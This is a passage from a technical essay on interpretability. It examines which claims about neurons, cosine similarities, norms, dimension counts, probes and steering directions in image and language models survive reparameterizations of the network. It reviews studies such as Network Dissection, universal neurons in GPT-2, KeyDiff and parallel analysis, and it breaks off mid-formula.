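Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the inspection of top images with a count in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled a dataset of images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They studied the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. A convolutional unit is a neuron that the network applies at every position in the image, so it produces a map of activations.

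For each unit, Bau and colleagues marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They compared these regions with those labelled with each concept, dividing the area of overlap by the area covered by either. They called the unit a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. The layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

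They then applied a random rotation to the 256 activations. The number of distinct detectors fell steadily as the rotation grew, and the fully rotated layer had 80% fewer. If concepts lay along most directions, as the 2013 result suggested, the count should have stayed about the same. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, and the count fell in both.

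The two methods probably disagree because top images show only a direction's most extreme responses. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a rotated direction's top images consistently show heads, but its overlap with heads across the whole dataset is lower than the best single unit's. A direction's ten strongest images can all show heads even though many other things activate it only slightly less.

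The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, however. If a unit's regions and a concept's regions have the same total area, they need to overlap by only about 8%. The experiment is good evidence that single units match concepts better than random mixtures do, but a unit that counts as a "detector" by this threshold may respond mostly to something else.

The rotation also removed no information, because a later layer can rotate the activations back. Zhou and colleagues tested this by rotating AlexNet's activations just before its last three layers and retraining those layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained without a rotation. Retraining failed in Brown and colleagues' experiment because they rotated the inputs to the activation functions. Zhou and colleagues rotated the outputs, which the next weight matrix can undo.

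Zhou and colleagues correctly conclude that two equivalent networks can differ in interpretability. But the rotated network isn't a reparameterization of AlexNet, because no choice of AlexNet's weights produces rotated activations at that point. The rotation amounts to an extra layer. If claims must be invariant only under reparameterizations that the existing architecture allows, a claim about AlexNet's units doesn't have to hold after the rotation.

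### Taking the activation function away

If the activation function aligns concepts with units, removing it should remove the alignment. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers. The first was a standard ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each residual block. The second was a ResNet-50 trained without those ReLUs but with the ones inside the blocks. The third was a ConvNeXt, a newer design with no activation function at that point. They rotated the block outputs and counted interpretable units the same way Bau and colleagues had.

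As the rotation increased, the proportion of interpretable units fell in the standard ResNet-50, stayed level in the modified one, and rose in the ConvNeXt. It also rose in a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50.

This is close to a direct test of the architectural part of the pragmatist view, which holds that nonlinear functions give certain axes a special role. The two ResNets have nearly the same architecture and learned from the same images, and the modified one still reached 76.1% accuracy. Godfrey and colleagues trained it with SGD and momentum, so the optimizer gave the axes no special role either. The ConvNeXt comparison is weaker because that network differs from a ResNet in many other ways.

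One weakness is that both networks without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so their counts could not fall as far. That can't explain why some counts rose. A rise is unexpected even if the original axes are arbitrary, because they should then do about as well as rotated ones.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests the same idea by moving the special axes instead of removing them. Its networks use new activation functions that act along directions other than the usual coordinate axes. After training, the activations clustered around the new directions and not the old axes. This fits the ResNet result well, although the experiment measures where activations cluster, not which concepts they represent.

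An activation function doesn't guarantee interpretable units, though. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations using their statistics over a batch of images, AlexNet's accuracy rose slightly but the number of detectors dropped considerably. The network still used ReLUs, and its axes were as well defined as before. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the representation away from those axes.

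### Circuits of neurons in language models

Most work on language models has assumed that neurons are poor units of analysis and has replaced them with learned features, usually from sparse autoencoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares the two on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for this preference. To test a circuit, the researchers set everything outside it to its average activation and check that the preference remains. They also set the circuit's own components to their average activations and check that the preference disappears.

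A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they used the outputs of the MLP block, after its second weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits made of those outputs needed about 100 times as many components.

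The paper attributes this difference to the activation function, which acts on the neurons but not on the outputs. That is plausible, but the comparison is less controlled than the one between the two ResNets because the number of available components also changes, from 14,336 neurons to 4,096 outputs in each of Llama's MLP blocks. A closer counterpart would rotate the neurons' activations and search for a circuit among the rotated coordinates.

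The method almost fully meets the purist's standard of invariance under reparameterization. It scores a neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between two inputs by the gradient, which measures how strongly the activation affects the output. In Llama's gated neurons, a reparameterization can multiply an activation by −3, but it also divides the gradient by −3, so the score stays the same. Steering a neuron by doubling its activation also has the same effect before and after the reparameterization, but setting the activation to a fixed value such as 5 does not.

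Only a change of sign affects these descriptions. The paper gives each neuron one description for its positive activations and another for its negative ones, and flipping a neuron's sign would swap them. Neuron 8079's link to state capitals belongs to its negative activations. That sign depends on which of several equivalent sets of weights is stored, but the neuron's effect on the model's answer does not.

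### One neuron, one concept

A neuron can be well defined without standing for a single concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studies how networks represent more features than they have dimensions, distinguishes these two properties. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons, but often they don't.

A neuron can help to produce an answer without having one meaning that explains why. In the agreement circuit, for example, neuron 725 in layer 19 is among the highest-scoring neurons at the word "secretaries". According to the automatic descriptions, its activation has one sign on text about chemical production and the opposite sign on French words such as "pourrait" ("could"), neither of which has much to do with whether "secretaries" is plural. The descriptions may be poor, and other neurons in the circuit look more relevant, such as one that responds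 to plural nouns in several languages.

Selection can also make neurons look easier to interpret than they are. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method gave 257 neurons high scores. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, mostly as expected. This is strong evidence about those groups but not about the other 234 neurons. The paper lists the number of neurons in a reasonably complete circuit as a limitation.

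*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits the weights of individual neurons in versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into several parts, each strongly related to only a few tokens in the vocabulary. Removing one part stopped the neuron from responding to certain inputs or from promoting a certain concept, but left its other roles in place. In direct comparisons, descriptions that combined all the parts beat descriptions based on the neuron's activations by two or three to one. Splitting up the neurons shouldn't have helped so much if each one stood for a single concept.

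Conversely, representing one concept can take several neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) finds interpretable features by identifying small groups of neurons that are active together. Repeating the procedure on those features merges narrow ones, such as JavaScript and Python, into broader ones, such as programming.

This is compatible with the purist's requirement, which doesn't limit how many concepts a neuron may represent. It does count against a pragmatist who infers that an axis means something simple because the architecture singles it out. Algebra can show that the architecture singles out an axis, but whether that axis has a simple meaning has to be checked neuron by neuron.

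### Whether the same neurons recur

The activation function fixes the neuron axes in every network, but each training run could still assign different features to them. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one model, they searched another model for the neuron whose activations correlated most highly with its own over 100 million tokens.

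With so many candidates, some will match well by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after mixing each layer's neurons using a random matrix, and subtracted the best correlation among the mixtures from the best among the real neurons. A neuron with a best match of 0.8 among real neurons and 0.2 among mixtures has an excess correlation of 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess, averaged over the other models, was above 0.5. About 1.3% of neurons in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and about 4% in GPT-2 small qualified.

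Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation. Some responded to a particular letter, one to medical text, and one to almost any token that follows a comma. Their activations were usually negative or near zero, with occasional large positive values, as expected of a neuron that detects one uncommon thing.

These models use GELU, so a reparameterization cannot flip the sign of a neuron's activations. In a model with gated neurons, the search would have to ignore the sign of the correlation, because a reparameterization could change a correlation of 1 to −1.

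Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and over 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6.

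Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means about 94% of GPT-2's neurons hardly matter, which is surprising enough to need a replication. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, which may explain part of the difference.

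Results for image classifiers are similar. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) finds that the axes of networks with different seeds, architectures and training data line up better than chance. But when Brown and colleagues matched the neurons of two networks as well as they could, making the networks 32 times as wide barely improved the correlation. Two trained networks also matched less well than two untrained ones, except when the networks were at their narrowest. The match improved a lot when the second network reused the first one's early layers and trained only the rest.

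A pragmatist can't assume that training puts the same features on the same neurons in each run. Someone who finds a "say a capital" neuron in one model has learned something about that model, but shouldn't expect another model to have a counterpart.

### Coordinates of the residual stream

Researchers sometimes also use "neuron" for a coordinate of the residual stream. No activation function acts on these coordinates, and in a model with RMSNorm, we can usually rotate them all and adjust the weights to match without changing any output. Training with Adam may make these axes special, as the outlier coordinates suggest, but that is a property of the trained weights that such a rotation can remove.

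de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how special the axes are in 12 language models. They matched each coordinate of one model's residual stream to the best-correlated coordinate of another's, and tested the match on sentences they had not used to find it. The average correlation was 0.27. After a random rotation it was 0.25. The difference is small, but it had the same sign for every pair of models.

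The original axes also matched brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and linguistic features such as correct grammar and emotional tone, slightly better than randomly rotated axes did. But a rotation chosen to maximize the match did far better than the original axes in nearly every comparison. de Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical". In Pythia models, the advantage over random rotations was close to zero before training and grew during training, so most of it is learned.

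An advantage this small could come partly from outlier coordinates rather than meaning. Suppose 767 of the 768 coordinates have the same variance and the other, unrelated to the concept of interest, has a standard deviation 11 times as large. A random rotation spreads that coordinate's variance over all 768 axes and raises the typical standard deviation by about 7.5%. Correlations of 0.27 then fall to 0.25, even if the other 767 axes were no better than any rotation of them. This can't happen if the coordinates are on a common scale before the rotation. However, de Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence because its very large activations had inflated their results.

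Models such as GPT-2 use a single matrix for embedding and readout, which restricts rotations. This restriction can't be the whole explanation either, because Pythia uses separate matrices and shows the advantage too. We could rotate MLP neurons as freely as the residual stream only if we removed the activation function, which would change what the network computes.

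## Claims about angles, norms and dimension counts

A claim that two inputs are similar may be based on the cosine between their hidden vectors. Rotations preserve angles, so such a claim fails only if a permitted reparameterization can stretch the vectors more in some directions than in others.

### Stretching the layer before a classifier

Cain measured the effect of stretching in the digits network and in a small convolutional network trained to 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Rewriting the hidden vectors just before the classifier changed no predictions in either network, but it changed the cosines between those vectors by an average of 0.133 in the digits network and 0.050 in the convolutional network.

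In both networks, the old and new lists of ten nearest neighbours had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.72. Cain reads this as roughly 28% of neighbours changing, but the correct figure is about 16%. Two lists of ten that share m entries have an overlap of m/(20 − m), which equals 0.72 when m is about 8.4, so the change replaced about 1.6 of the ten neighbours.

The effect grows with the matrix's condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which it stretches a vector. At a condition number of 20, the CIFAR-10 cosines changed by 0.08 on average, about 2.3 of the ten neighbours were new, and 37% of the images had a different nearest neighbour. At a condition number of 1, the matrix was a rotation and the cosines stayed the same.

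The transformed networks probably don't keep their original architecture. In networks like these, the hidden vector is normally the output of a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which never returns a negative number. A general matrix D makes some entries negative, so no earlier weights could make the layer produce Dh. The network then needs an extra linear layer to apply D, as the rotated AlexNet did.

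If so, Cain's numbers apply to an enlarged architecture. Part of the conclusion still holds for ReLU, because the original architecture lets us rescale each neuron. The activations (1,2) and (2,1) have a cosine of 0.8, and tripling the first neuron turns them into (3,2) and (6,1), with a cosine of 0.91. The conclusion fails for GELU neurons, which we can only reorder, and in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, where every permitted map has a condition number of 1. Cain acknowledges that normalization layers and residual connections may restrict the freedom in larger models.

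### Cosines that training leaves open

Even where the architecture permits stretching, training might determine a single set of angles. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that whether it does can depend on a detail of the training objective. The paper studies recommender systems that give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

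Suppose one user watched item 1 twice and item 2 once, and a second user did the reverse. The data matrix X is [[2,1],[1,2]]. Its singular values are 3, along the direction (1,1), and 1, along (1,−1). The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors.

One objective adds a penalty on the squared size of the product ABᵀ. With a penalty strength of 1, the best product is [[0.7,0.2],[0.2,0.7]], and the predicted scores for the first user are 1.6 and 1.1. But the objective depends on A and B only through their product, so the item vectors can be (s, t) and (s, −t) for any nonzero s and t. The first user's vector is then (1.35/s, 0.25/t), and the second user's changes to match.

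| Item vectors | First user's vector | First user's scores | Cosine between the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), (1,−1) | (1.35, 0.25) | 1.6, 1.1 | 0 |
| (2,1), (2,−1) | (0.675, 0.25) | 1.6, 1.1 | 0.6 |
| (1,2), (1,−2) | (1.35, 0.125) | 1.6, 1.1 | −0.6 |

The cosine can take any value between −1 and 1. The top row is one case of a general finding that Steck and colleagues call "quite a bizarre result". When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one of the best solutions puts every pair of different items at right angles, so each item is similar only to itself.

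Their other objective penalizes the user vectors and the item vectors separately, much as weight decay does. This determines the vectors up to a rotation, so every cosine is unique. In the example, the cosine between the items is 1/(2 − λ), where λ is the penalty strength. It is 0.57 for λ = 0.25, 0.67 for λ = 0.5 and 0.91 for λ = 0.9. The cosine therefore depends on a setting that engineers usually choose to improve prediction accuracy. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosines are the best measure of similarity.

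They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. Under the first objective, equally good solutions implied very different groupings of the items. One of their remedies is to compare the predictions instead of the vectors. In the example, the predicted scores (1.6, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.6) give the two users a cosine of 0.93 in every row of the table.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training causes the problem, not the cosine. If training keeps every item vector at length one, the dimensions can't be rescaled freely, because rescaling would change the lengths. Normalizing after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary rescaling has already changed the directions.

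This is right when there are enough items, but it can fail when there are too few, a case the proof does not cover. In the example, requiring length one means only that s² + t² = 1, which still allows every cosine between −1 and 1. Ruling out every stretch in d dimensions takes d(d + 1)/2 items in general position. Steck and colleagues' simulation used 50 dimensions, so it needed 1,275 items, but it had only 1,000.

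The queries and keys of an attention head without RoPE correspond to the users and items, and weight decay corresponds to the separate penalty. That penalty can also change what the model computes. In the example, λ = 1 removes the weaker direction. In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) found that weight decay similarly lowered the rank of the product of the query and key matrices in trained attention layers, and that this can damage a language model's performance.

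However, the usual form of weight decay doesn't balance the two matrices by itself. As *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out, it multiplies both by the same factor, which leaves the ratio of their norms unchanged. Any movement towards balance has to come from the gradient steps.

### Choosing cache entries by cosine

KeyDiff is a harder case for the purist because it relies on cosines and works well. It averages the keys in a head's cache and deletes those with the highest cosine to the average, so the most distinctive keys stay. In *KeyDiff*, Park, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested it on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. Two Llama models scored within 0.04% of their full-cache results when the cache was limited to 8,192 tokens, and lost at most 1.5% when it was limited to 6,144.

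KeyDiff surprisingly keeps the right keys without using any queries. Park and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.94 between a key's distinctiveness and the attention it received in Llama-3.2-3B. They explain this by three regularities in trained heads: most keys point in nearly the same direction as the average key, most keys have similar norms, and the average key has a negative cosine similarity with the average query. A key that attracts attention has to point towards the queries, and therefore away from the other keys.

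The KeyDiff paper also proves a bound. If a query has cosine α < 0 with the average key and β > 0 with some particular key, the cosine between that key and the average key is at most 1 − (β − α)²/2. With α = −0.6 and β = 0.6, that is 0.28. The bound shows that keys aligned with the query must be distinctive, but KeyDiff relies on the converse, that distinctive keys are aligned with the query. A key at right angles to both the query and the average key would be distinctive but attract little attention. The correlation of 0.94 is evidence that such keys are rare.

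Part of this explanation is independent of the coordinates. A rewriting preserves every dot product between a query and a key, and therefore also the dot product of the average query with the average key. It preserves the sign of the cosine between these averages, but not its size. The negative scores between typical queries and typical keys are therefore a fact about the computation, while the keys' similar directions and norms are a fact about the stored weights.

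The choice of keys depends on those weights too. Suppose a cache has room for two of the keys (2,1,0), (2,−1,0), (2,0,1.5) and (2,0,−1.5), whose average is (2,0,0). The first two have a cosine of 0.89 with the average and the last two 0.80, so KeyDiff keeps the last two. Doubling the second entry of every key and halving that of every query preserves all the attention scores. But the first two keys become (2,2,0) and (2,−2,0), with a cosine of 0.71, so KeyDiff keeps them instead. RoPE doesn't prevent this if the three entries belong to different coordinate pairs.

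Cosines also ignore norms. *DensityKV* (2026), a compression method for models that generate video, uses distances between keys because keys with a cosine of 1 can receive arbitrarily different scores. For example, the query (1,0) gives the key (1,0) a score of 1 and the key (10,0) a score of 10. KeyDiff can ignore norms where they are nearly equal.

KeyDiff's success shows that training left these models in coordinates where the cosine between keys is a good substitute for attention. The method also beat its rivals on Qwen2.5 models, so those coordinates aren't specific to one training run or one developer. That supports the pragmatist, who expects training to favour similar coordinates in different models. KeyDiff's success doesn't show that an attention head uses cosines between keys, and no step in the head computes one.

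A good test would be to rescale each head's coordinate pairs at random, as RoPE permits, and run KeyDiff again. The full-cache results would stay the same, so any drop in KeyDiff's score would measure how much the method depends on the trained coordinates.

Verma, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VFold*, ran a similar experiment in reverse, with values instead of keys. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors for the same token in neighbouring layers have a cosine near zero. This doesn't show that the layers store unrelated information, because each layer's values have their own GL(d_head) symmetry, which makes the cosine between layers arbitrary. Verma and colleagues reordered the heads in one layer and applied an invertible matrix to each head's values, building both changes into the weights without changing the function the model computes. On new text, the average of the two layers' values then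 had a cosine of about 0.85 with each of them. If the two layers' vectors have equal lengths, the cosine between them is roughly 0.45.

This made it possible to store one averaged value vector for two layers. On RULER, a test of long-context retrieval and reasoning, Llama scored 92.5 with the full cache, 79.6 with plain averaging and 91.1 with averaging after the rewriting. On Qwen3-8B the three scores were 93.1, 78.8 and 91.6. Two sets of weights that computed the same function thus differed by about 12 points once their hidden vectors were compressed, so engineers have good reason to choose coordinates rather than accept the ones training produced.

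Verma and colleagues first suspected a hidden similarity because the two layers' values scored high on centered kernel alignment. That score isn't invariant under GL(d_head), so it doesn't meet the purist's standard for values either. The alignment worked on new text, which is better evidence of the similarity.

### Counting dimensions

Hidden vectors usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so a claim like "this layer uses about 40 dimensions" needs a rule for which directions count. Karasan tests a rule called parallel analysis. The researcher puts the hidden vectors for a text into a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate, and finds the variance along each principal component. The researcher then shuffles each column separately, which keeps each coordinate's values but breaks the correlations between coordinates, and computes the variances again. After many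 such shuffles, the researcher counts the original components from the largest down, stopping at the first whose variance is not above the 95th percentile of the variances from the shuffled tables.

Unlike a cosine, this count can change under rotation. Suppose all the vectors lie along the first coordinate axis, with variance 1. Shuffling the first column only reorders its values, so the largest variance after shuffling is also 1. The original variance doesn't exceed this, so the count is 0. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees gives two perfectly correlated columns, each with variance 0.5, and the largest component still has variance 1. Shuffling now breaks the correlation, and with enough tokens the largest variance drops to about 0.5, so the count becomes 1.

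In general, the average covariance matrix after shuffling keeps the diagonal of the original covariance matrix and has zeros elsewhere. A rotation preserves the eigenvalues of the original matrix but changes its diagonal, so it changes the shuffled side of the comparison but not the original side. Karasan proves that the same failure occurs under the smaller set of rotations that LayerNorm allows. The proof uses a rotation that keeps the all-ones vector fixed and sends (1,0,0) to (2/3,2/3,−1/3). With 40 or more tokens, this rotation changes the count from 0 to 1.

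A better way of shuffling can't solve the problem. We might want a reference table, computed from the data alone, that meets three conditions:

1. Each coordinate keeps its distribution of values.
2. Rotating the data rotates the reference in the same way.
3. The correlations between coordinates disappear.

Karasan's main theorem is that these conditions are incompatible. A rotation can take the first coordinate axis to any direction, so a reference that meets the first two conditions must keep the distribution of values along every direction. Those distributions determine the set of vectors, so the reference can only be the original rows in a different order, and it has the same correlations as the data. Shuffling columns separately violates the second condition, and drawing random vectors from a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction violates the first. The theorem requires the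 full set of rotations, so it covers RMSNorm models but not LayerNorm ones.

Karasan tested how much this matters in practice by using parallel analysis as one step in judging whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method keeps the components that pass, measures how much of the answer's hidden vectors lies in the space they span, and compares that score with a threshold. The texts came from financial filings, scientific papers and Wikipedia-style questions, in pairs with and without the evidence. The five models were three small Qwen models, SmolLM2-1.7B and Pythia-1B. Five rotations per model and three kinds of text gave 75 comparisons.

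In the median comparison, the rotation changed the number of components for 79% of the texts, and for 26% of them it reversed the decision about the evidence. It also reversed the order of the two texts in 10% of pairs. In the least affected comparison, 59% of the counts changed.

The controls rule out random shuffling and variance rescaling as explanations for the changed counts. To test shuffling, Karasan repeated the analysis on the unrotated vectors of the four RMSNorm models with new shuffles. Only 74 of 1,200 counts changed, and no decisions did. The method also first rescales every coordinate to the same variance, a step that itself depends on the coordinates. Without that step, the variances along the principal components stayed the same to within rounding error, and 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed. Across 72 combinations of settings, the median share of changed counts never fell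 below 86%.

The same reservation about architecture applies here as to Cain's networks. The Qwen and SmolLM2 models in this study use one matrix as both embedding table and readout, so a general rotation requires storing two matrices. The counts also changed in Pythia, which already stores the two separately.

The changes were mostly small. The median count was 39 before the rotations and 37 after, and a typical count moved by 2. But these rotations tend to spread variance evenly over the coordinates. Karasan also proves that an equally permissible rotation, which aligns one coordinate with the largest principal component, brings the count to 0. Even the approximate claim of "about 40 dimensions" is therefore about the weights.

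The decisions may also have been fragile because the score separated texts with and without evidence only moderately well, with a median AUROC of 0.703, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many texts probably lay close to the threshold, and Karasan didn't adjust it after the rotations.

Two invariant alternatives did about as well. One keeps the fewest principal components that account for 90% of the variance, and the other gives every component a weight that increases with its variance. Their AUROCs were 0.697 and 0.712, and rotations changed their scores by less than one part in ten million. However, none of the scores consistently beat the probability the model assigned to the answer, which doesn't require hidden vectors.

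Other dimension counts are invariant under different sets of reparameterizations. Suppose the variances along two principal components are 4 and 1. The exact rank is 2, and no invertible linear map changes it. The participation ratio, a common measure of effective rank, divides the square of the total variance by the sum of the squared variances, which gives 25/17 = 1.47. Doubling all the vectors makes the variances 16 and 4 and leaves the ratio unchanged. Doubling them only along the second component makes both variances 4 and raises the ratio to 2. A count of components with variance above 3 changes even when all the vectors are doubled, rising from 1 to 2.

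### Norms

A reparameterization can multiply every vector in the residual stream by the same positive number, so claims about their absolute size are not invariant. If one model's residual stream vectors have an average length of 50 and another's 200, we learn nothing about the models' computations from the difference, because either model could be rescaled to match the other.

Ratios of vector lengths within one stream stay the same under reparameterization, so researchers can compare how much the stream grows over the layers of Llama and of GPT-J, provided they first subtract each vector's mean in GPT-J, which uses LayerNorm. They can also claim that one token's vector is three times as long as another's at the same layer, or that a block adds a vector a tenth as long as the one already in the stream.

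The same distinction matters for reporting how strongly a researcher steered a model. Adding a vector of length 5 to a stream vector of length 50 changes it by 10%, but only by 5% after a reparameterization that doubles the stream's length. Yao and colleagues point out that published methods also follow different conventions. One makes vector lengths equal across behaviours but not across layers, and another doesn't rescale them at all, so the same coefficient produces different displacements. Reporting the strength as a fraction of the stream's length at that layer avoids both problems.

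For keys, queries and values, even ratios of lengths can change. The keys (1,0) and (0,1) have equal lengths, but a permitted rewriting can make one twice as long as the other. Without RoPE, this is possible for any two keys that point in different directions.

### Cosines in the residual stream

Yao and colleagues classify common measurements by the largest group of transformations that leaves each one unchanged. Combining their list with Karasan's result and the reparameterizations that transformers allow gives the following for two reading points.

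| Measurement | Survives in the residual stream (RMSNorm)? | Survives among values? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | Yes | Yes |
| Canonical correlations between two sets of vectors | Yes | Yes |
| Effective rank | Yes | No |
| Cosine | Yes | No |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | No |
| Ratio of two norms | Yes | No |
| Absolute norm | No | No |
| Components above a fixed variance | No | No |
| Components that pass parallel analysis | No | No |

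So the purist has no objection to most angular claims about the residual stream, where researchers make many such claims. Cain's general warning that cosines are arbitrary, which is based on the freedom of GL(d), doesn't apply there.

A recent theory shows how informative such claims can be. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes that a model represents a graded concept, such as the year, as a curve, and that the cosine between nearby points on the curve depends only on the distance between the corresponding values. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. If the cosine is about 1 − cδ² for years that are δ apart, the distance between their vectors is about √(2c)·δ. Lengths along the curve, which are sums of many such small distances, are therefore proportional to spans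 of time. In GPT-2's vectors for the years 1900 to 1999, the order along the curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99.

The theory makes a weaker claim and a stronger one. The weaker claim is that years form a curve without crossings, or that dates form a loop. This would remain true under any invertible linear map, so a researcher could also make such a claim about value vectors. The stronger claim is that equal spans of time have equal lengths along the curve. It depends on angles, and it stays true under reparameterization of the residual stream only because the normalizer rules out stretching. For GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, it also requires subtracting each vector's mean. Modell and colleagues found similar shapes for colours and dates in OpenAI's text embeddings. Those vectors are the model's output, so no reparameterization can change them, and their cosines are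 properties of the function the model computes.

A cosine can be invariant under reparameterization and still be uninformative. The residual stream vectors (10,1,0) and (10,0,1) have a cosine of 0.99, but this is unremarkable if every input in the dataset has a first coordinate near 10. After subtracting the shared part (10,0,0), the cosine is 0. Both numbers are invariant in an RMSNorm model, because the shared part rotates and rescales along with everything else. A block whose weights ignore the shared direction effectively receives two orthogonal vectors, whereas a block that reads mainly that direction receives nearly identical inputs. A researcher therefore has to check which directions the later weights respond to before claiming that the model treats the two inputs alike.

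## Claims about feature directions, probes and learned dictionaries

The survey by Lee and colleagues separates three meanings of "the model represents truthfulness as a direction": the differences between examples of the concept lie in one shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, or adding a steering vector can change it. Yao and colleagues add a fourth, in which every hidden vector is a sum of a few feature directions drawn from a long list. These claims concern different mathematical objects, and reparameterizing the network changes each one differently.

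Suppose a rewriting turns every hidden vector h into Dh + t, where t is a fixed shift.

| What the "direction" is | After the rewriting | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A displacement v between two hidden vectors | Dv | Which displacements are equal or parallel |
| A linear readout w with bias b | D⁻ᵀw, with bias b − (D⁻ᵀw)·t | The score of every input |
| A subspace U of displacements | Every vector in U multiplied by D | Its dimension, and which subspaces it contains |
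| One element e of a sparse sum | De | How active the element is on each input |

The claim also depends on how the researcher finds the direction. A researcher can compute the difference between two averages without an inner product, but finding the first principal component requires one, because it is the direction of greatest variance. If the variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the component lies along the first axis. Tripling the second coordinate raises its variance to 9 and moves the component to the second axis.

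### Turning a readout into a displacement

Adding the toy network's readout to a hidden vector had different effects in two equivalent networks. Yao and colleagues give a short proof that no nonzero rule for converting readouts into displacements avoids this for every invertible matrix.

If a rule f that turns each readout w into a displacement f(w) is equivariant, it must send every readout to zero. Equivariance means that f(D⁻ᵀw) = Df(w) for every invertible D. Let w = (1, 0, …, 0), which reads off the first coordinate, and write f(w) as (p, q), where q holds the remaining coordinates. If D never changes a vector's first coordinate, then D⁻ᵀw = w, so D must leave f(w) unchanged. One such D adds the first coordinate to the second, which leaves (p, q) unchanged only if p = 0. Another doubles every coordinate except the first, which forces q = 0. So f(w) is zero. Some D⁻ᵀ turns w into any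 other nonzero readout, and D times zero is zero, so f sends every nonzero readout to zero. It also sends the zero readout to zero, since D = 2I gives f(0) = 2f(0).

The proof needs at least two dimensions. In one dimension, D is a number a, a readout w becomes w/a, and the rule f(w) = 1/w works.

A penalty on the squared size of a probe's weights also depends on a choice of metric, because stretching the hidden space changes which weights count as small.

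In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, every permitted reparameterization combines a rotation or reflection Q with a scale c. It maps a displacement v to cQv and a readout w to Qw/c, so both directions change in the same way. A researcher can therefore steer along a probe's direction there, as long as the length of the steering vector comes from something other than the probe's length. Yao and colleagues give the example of a method that scales the steering vector by the standard deviation of the activations along the probe's direction, which grows in proportion to c, as the length of a displacement should.

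The dot product can still be a poor way to make the conversion. Suppose each hidden vector is (s + n, n), where s is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is unrelated noise. The readout (1, −1) cancels the noise and returns s exactly, but changing a statement from false to true moves the hidden vector by (2, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also lower the second coordinate, which doesn't depend on whether the statement is true.

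*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the readout a filter and the displacement a pattern. Multiplying the filter by Σ, the covariance of the hidden vectors, recovers the pattern. If true and false statements are equally common and n has variance v, then Σ is [[1 + v, v],[v, v]] and Σ(1,−1) = (1,0). Like the causal inner product, this conversion uses a covariance as well as the readout, so it still works after the hidden vectors are multiplied by any invertible matrix.

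In real models, the filter (the probe's weights) and the pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen, while the median cosine between the pattern and the difference between class averages was 0.99. The weights also depended more on the training questions than the patterns did. Among five versions of each probe, fitted to different subsets of the questions, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of about 0.83, compared with 0.99 for the least similar pair of patterns.

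### Does the best probe steer best?

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Each direction has the form

(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

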